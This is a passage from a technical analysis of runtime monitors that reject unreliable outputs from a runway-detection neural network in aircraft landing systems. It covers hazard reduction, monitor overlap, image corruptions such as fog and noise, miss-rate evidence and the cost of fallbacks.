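| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% | 27% |
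| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% | 24% |

The three monitors together reduce the hazard from 0.202 to 0.105. A hazard of 0.202 means that the detector was wrong on about 447 of the 2,212 images. The monitors rejected about 215 of these, along with about 688 images that the detector had handled correctly. They accepted the remaining 1,309 or so images, and the detector was wrong on 232 of them.

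So the hazard per image fell by almost half, mostly because the landing system used the detector less often. The error rate among the accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%, so a detection that the system uses is nearly as likely to be wrong as before.

Rejecting 41% of the images at random would catch about 41% of the errors, for a safety gain of 0.082 and a residual hazard of 0.120. The monitors' safety gain was 0.097, so about 0.015 of it, or 32 images, comes from their information about the images.

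The OMS monitor provides most of that advantage. It rejected about 234 images and caught 88 errors, whereas a random selection of the same size would have caught about 47. The ODD monitor caught 102 errors, compared with about 92 for a random selection, and the OOD monitor caught 91, compared with 85. If the images were independent, the number of errors caught by random selections of those sizes would have a standard deviation of 7 or 8, so the ODD and OOD results are compatible with chance. The images are not independent, because there are 28 per runway on average, so the true uncertainty is larger.

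Adding the OOD monitor to the other two shows the same thing. It raises the safety gain by 0.023 and the availability cost by 0.108, so the model had got about 18% of the additional rejected images wrong. The error rate was about the same among all the images that the other two monitors had accepted, so rejecting as many of those images at random would have caught about as many errors.

This comparison slightly undervalues the ODD monitor. The monitor is meant to enforce a specification, and an aircraft outside the specified approach shouldn't be using the system even if the detector is right. Its availability cost of 0.159 also depends on how many approaches outside the specification the test set contains, which may be far more than an airline would fly. Among the images inside the ODD, the OOD and OMS monitors lowered the error rate from 19.6% to 17.7% by rejecting about a quarter of them.

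The OOD monitor's false alarms are harder to defend. If Dario and colleagues used the 1% threshold they give as an example, the four checks should reject at most 8% of images like those in training. The monitor rejected 19% of the test set, and about 18% of the test images within the ODD. Twenty-two training runways may be too few to show the normal range of brightness, colour and edges around airports.

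Dario and colleagues acknowledge that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. They deliberately kept the OOD monitor simple, and they aimed to show that the three categories complement each other.

### How far the monitors overlap

The monitors' combined safety gain is 0.097, less than the 0.127 they would achieve if each caught different errors (0.046 + 0.041 + 0.040). Some errors therefore triggered more than one alarm.

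The results for pairs can be used to estimate how many errors more than one monitor caught. The ODD and OOD monitors have separate gains of 0.046 and 0.041 and a joint gain of 0.074, so both caught the same errors on 0.013 of the images. The same subtraction gives 0.012 for ODD and OMS, and 0.010 for OOD and OMS. Subtracting these three overlaps from 0.127, the sum of the three separate gains, leaves 0.092, which excludes the errors that all three monitors caught. The actual gain is 0.097, so all three caught the same error on about 0.005 of the images, or about 11 images, though rounding in the published figures makes this estimate uncertain.

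About 0.072 of the gain, or three quarters, therefore comes from errors that only one monitor caught. This supports the claim that the monitors are complementary. But monitors that knew nothing about each other's errors would also overlap to some extent. The three monitors missed 77%, 80% and 80% of the errors. If their misses were independent, all three would have missed

0.772 × 0.797 × 0.802 = 49%

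of the errors, which gives a residual hazard of 0.100. The measured value was 0.105, or 52% of the errors. The monitors' misses therefore coincided slightly more often than chance would predict.

False alarms also overlap, so the monitors' combined availability cost (0.311) is lower than the sum of their individual availability costs (0.375). But false alarms overlap proportionally less than correct alarms, so adding monitors raised the availability cost faster than it raised the benefit.

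On the same figures, the two-alarm rule would have caught errors on about 2.5% of the images and rejected correct detections on about 5.8%. The error rate among accepted images would have been 19.3%, higher than with the OMS monitor alone. The any-alarm rule suits these monitors better, as expected when each targets a different kind of error.

### Brighter, blurred, foggy and noisy images

In a second test, Dario and colleagues altered all 2,212 images in five ways, at three strengths each. The aircraft's recorded position didn't change, so the ODD monitor could not detect the alterations, and the test covers only the other two monitors. These are nine of the fifteen results:

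| Alteration | Hazard without monitor | OOD: residual hazard | OOD: availability cost | OMS: residual hazard | OMS: availability cost | Both: residual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small | 0.281 | 0.043 | 0.572 | 0.215 | 0.085 | 0.033 |
| Defocus, small | 0.246 | 0.173 | 0.267 | 0.192 | 0.082 | 0.141 |
| Defocus, large | 0.616 | 0 | 0.384 | 0.486 | 0.154 | 0 |
| Fog, small | 0.242 | 0.153 | 0.311 | 0.192 | 0.076 | 0.126 |
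| Fog, large | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 0.213 | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.326 | 0.108 | 0.275 |
| Frosted blur, large | 0.407 | 0.124 | 0.433 | 0.324 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Noise, small | 0.319 | 0 | 0.679 | 0.280 | 0.114 | 0 |
| Noise, large | 0.816 | 0 | 0.184 | 0.769 | 0.085 | 0 |

The OOD monitor did best in the conditions where the detector made the most errors. With large noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of the images, and the OOD monitor rejected all of them. In six of the fifteen conditions, its residual hazard was zero because it rejected every image or nearly every one. With small noise, this meant losing the detector's correct results on 68% of the images.

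Dario and colleagues consider such drawbacks acceptable because these conditions are rare. In fog, the drawbacks are also better justified because the specification excludes fog. The ODD monitor had no weather data, so the OOD monitor enforced part of the specification instead.

The monitors did poorly on frosted blur, an effect that resembles looking through frosted glass. At medium strength, it nearly doubled the detector's errors, but the OOD monitor rejected 19.4% of the images, almost the same share as for unaltered images. The blur apparently left the four image statistics within their normal ranges. Even with both monitors, the detector was wrong on 41% of the accepted images.

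The OOD monitor was also poor at choosing between images within a condition. In light fog, 25.5% of the images it accepted were wrong, compared with 24.2% before any rejections. Accepted images were also wrong slightly more often than the unfiltered ones in five other conditions. The monitor can identify a bad condition and reject most of its images, but it can't predict which foggy images the detector will get wrong because it doesn't take the model into account.

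The OMS monitor had the advantage on unaltered images but lost it under these fifteen conditions. On average, it caught 19% of the errors and rejected 17% of the correct detections, so it barely distinguished between them. With large noise, the detector was wrong on only 36% of the images the monitor rejected, compared with 82% of all images.

The monitor's design may explain this. It examines the features of each runway that the network detects. If noise hides the runway completely, the network may detect nothing, and the monitor then has no features to examine and raises no alarm. It can still reject images with a detection, including correct ones. A separate check for missing detections would be easy to add to a landing system, because a runway should always be in view during the approach.

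In the two tests, the OMS monitor provided nearly all the useful information on ordinary images, and the OOD monitor did so on badly degraded ones. This is a good reason to use both monitors on an aircraft that encounters both kinds of image.

### Evidence for a monitor's miss rate

A developer who includes monitors in a safety argument has to justify the claimed rate at which they miss errors. Suppose a detector is wrong on one image in 1,000 and its monitor misses 10% of those errors. The system then accepts a wrong output on one image in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing that the miss rate is at most 10% takes 30 errors without a single miss, and finding 30 errors takes about 30,000 labelled images. But if the whole system accepted no wrong output on 30,000 images, that would already show a failure rate of at most one in 10,000. In this example the monitor makes the system safer but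 doesn't reduce the testing needed to demonstrate the failure rate.

Developers can save effort by producing errors deliberately, for example with artificial noise, but the resulting miss rate applies only to that kind of error. The OOD monitor missed none of the errors under large noise but 85% of those under medium frosted blur.

If two monitors each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss the same error 1% of the time. In that case, the 30 errors that support each separate figure also support the combined one. Testing the combined figure without assuming independence takes about 300 errors.

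Monitors that share a blind spot can miss the same errors. Suppose each of two monitors misses 20% of errors, half of each monitor's misses are errors that neither can detect, and the rest are independent. About 11% of errors then get past both monitors, compared with 4% if all misses were independent. In the landing system, mistaking a taxiway for a runway could be an error that no monitor detects. The aircraft is in the right place, the image has ordinary brightness and colour, and the network's features resemble those of a correct detection, so all three monitors would accept it.

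The runway data contain only a slight excess of shared misses, which is encouraging, but they come from one detector and one dataset. An argument for another system would need its own count of the errors that every monitor missed. Developers can easily publish that count, since it is the residual hazard of the combined monitors.

An accepted prediction also has no probability of error attached unless someone supplies one. *CUBICS* (2026) criticises runtime monitoring for usually reporting only whether the system has violated a constraint. In the runway tests, when neither the OOD nor the OMS monitor raised an alarm, the chance of error was 18% on unaltered images and 41% under medium frosted blur. The system would have to identify the current condition to attach the right figure. *CUBICS* points out that the condition can itself be uncertain, for example when it is neither clearly raining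 nor clearly dry.

Engineers can also use monitors to test the safety argument while the system is running. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) links safety indicators, measured over a recent window, to particular claims in the argument. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. In its standard form, 98 observations for a claim and none against it give a belief of 0.98 and an uncertainty of 0.02.

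One contrary observation would lower the belief only to about 0.97, which is a slow reaction if the observation is a sign of danger. The method therefore treats a claim as refuted as soon as an early-warning indicator contradicts it. For the landing system, a claim might be that the OOD monitor rejects fewer than 5% of images on approaches within the specification. A rejection rate of 19%, as in the test, would refute this claim and show the operator that the training data don't represent these runways, even if nobody yet knows which detections were wrong.

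### The cost of an unsafe fallback

The experiment's version of the metrics assumes that a rejection is always safe. In Guerin and colleagues' general definition, the safety gain can be negative, because a monitor may cause more danger than it prevents.

To see when this would happen, let a wrong detection that the system uses count as a harm of 1, and let each fallback cause a harm of *h*. With all three monitors, the total harm per image is

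0.105 + 0.408*h*,

because the monitors reject 40.8% of the images. Without monitors it is 0.202. The two are equal when *h* is about 0.24. If the fallback is more than a quarter as harmful as a wrong detection, the system is safer without the three monitors than with them.

The break-even value equals the share of rejected images whose predictions were wrong. It is 0.38 for the OMS monitor alone, so that monitor would still improve safety with a considerably worse fallback. For the OOD monitor alone, it is 0.21.

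The harm from a rejection depends partly on how long it lasts and how close the aircraft is to the runway. Losing one image hardly matters if the next arrives a fraction of a second later and the monitors accept it. But fog and unfamiliar terrain persist, so the OOD monitor is likely to reject a long run of images and leave the aircraft without the system for much of the approach. A pilot who takes control two nautical miles from the runway has time to look for it or to climb away, but has only a few seconds at 0.08 nautical miles (about 150 metres), the lower limit of the specification.
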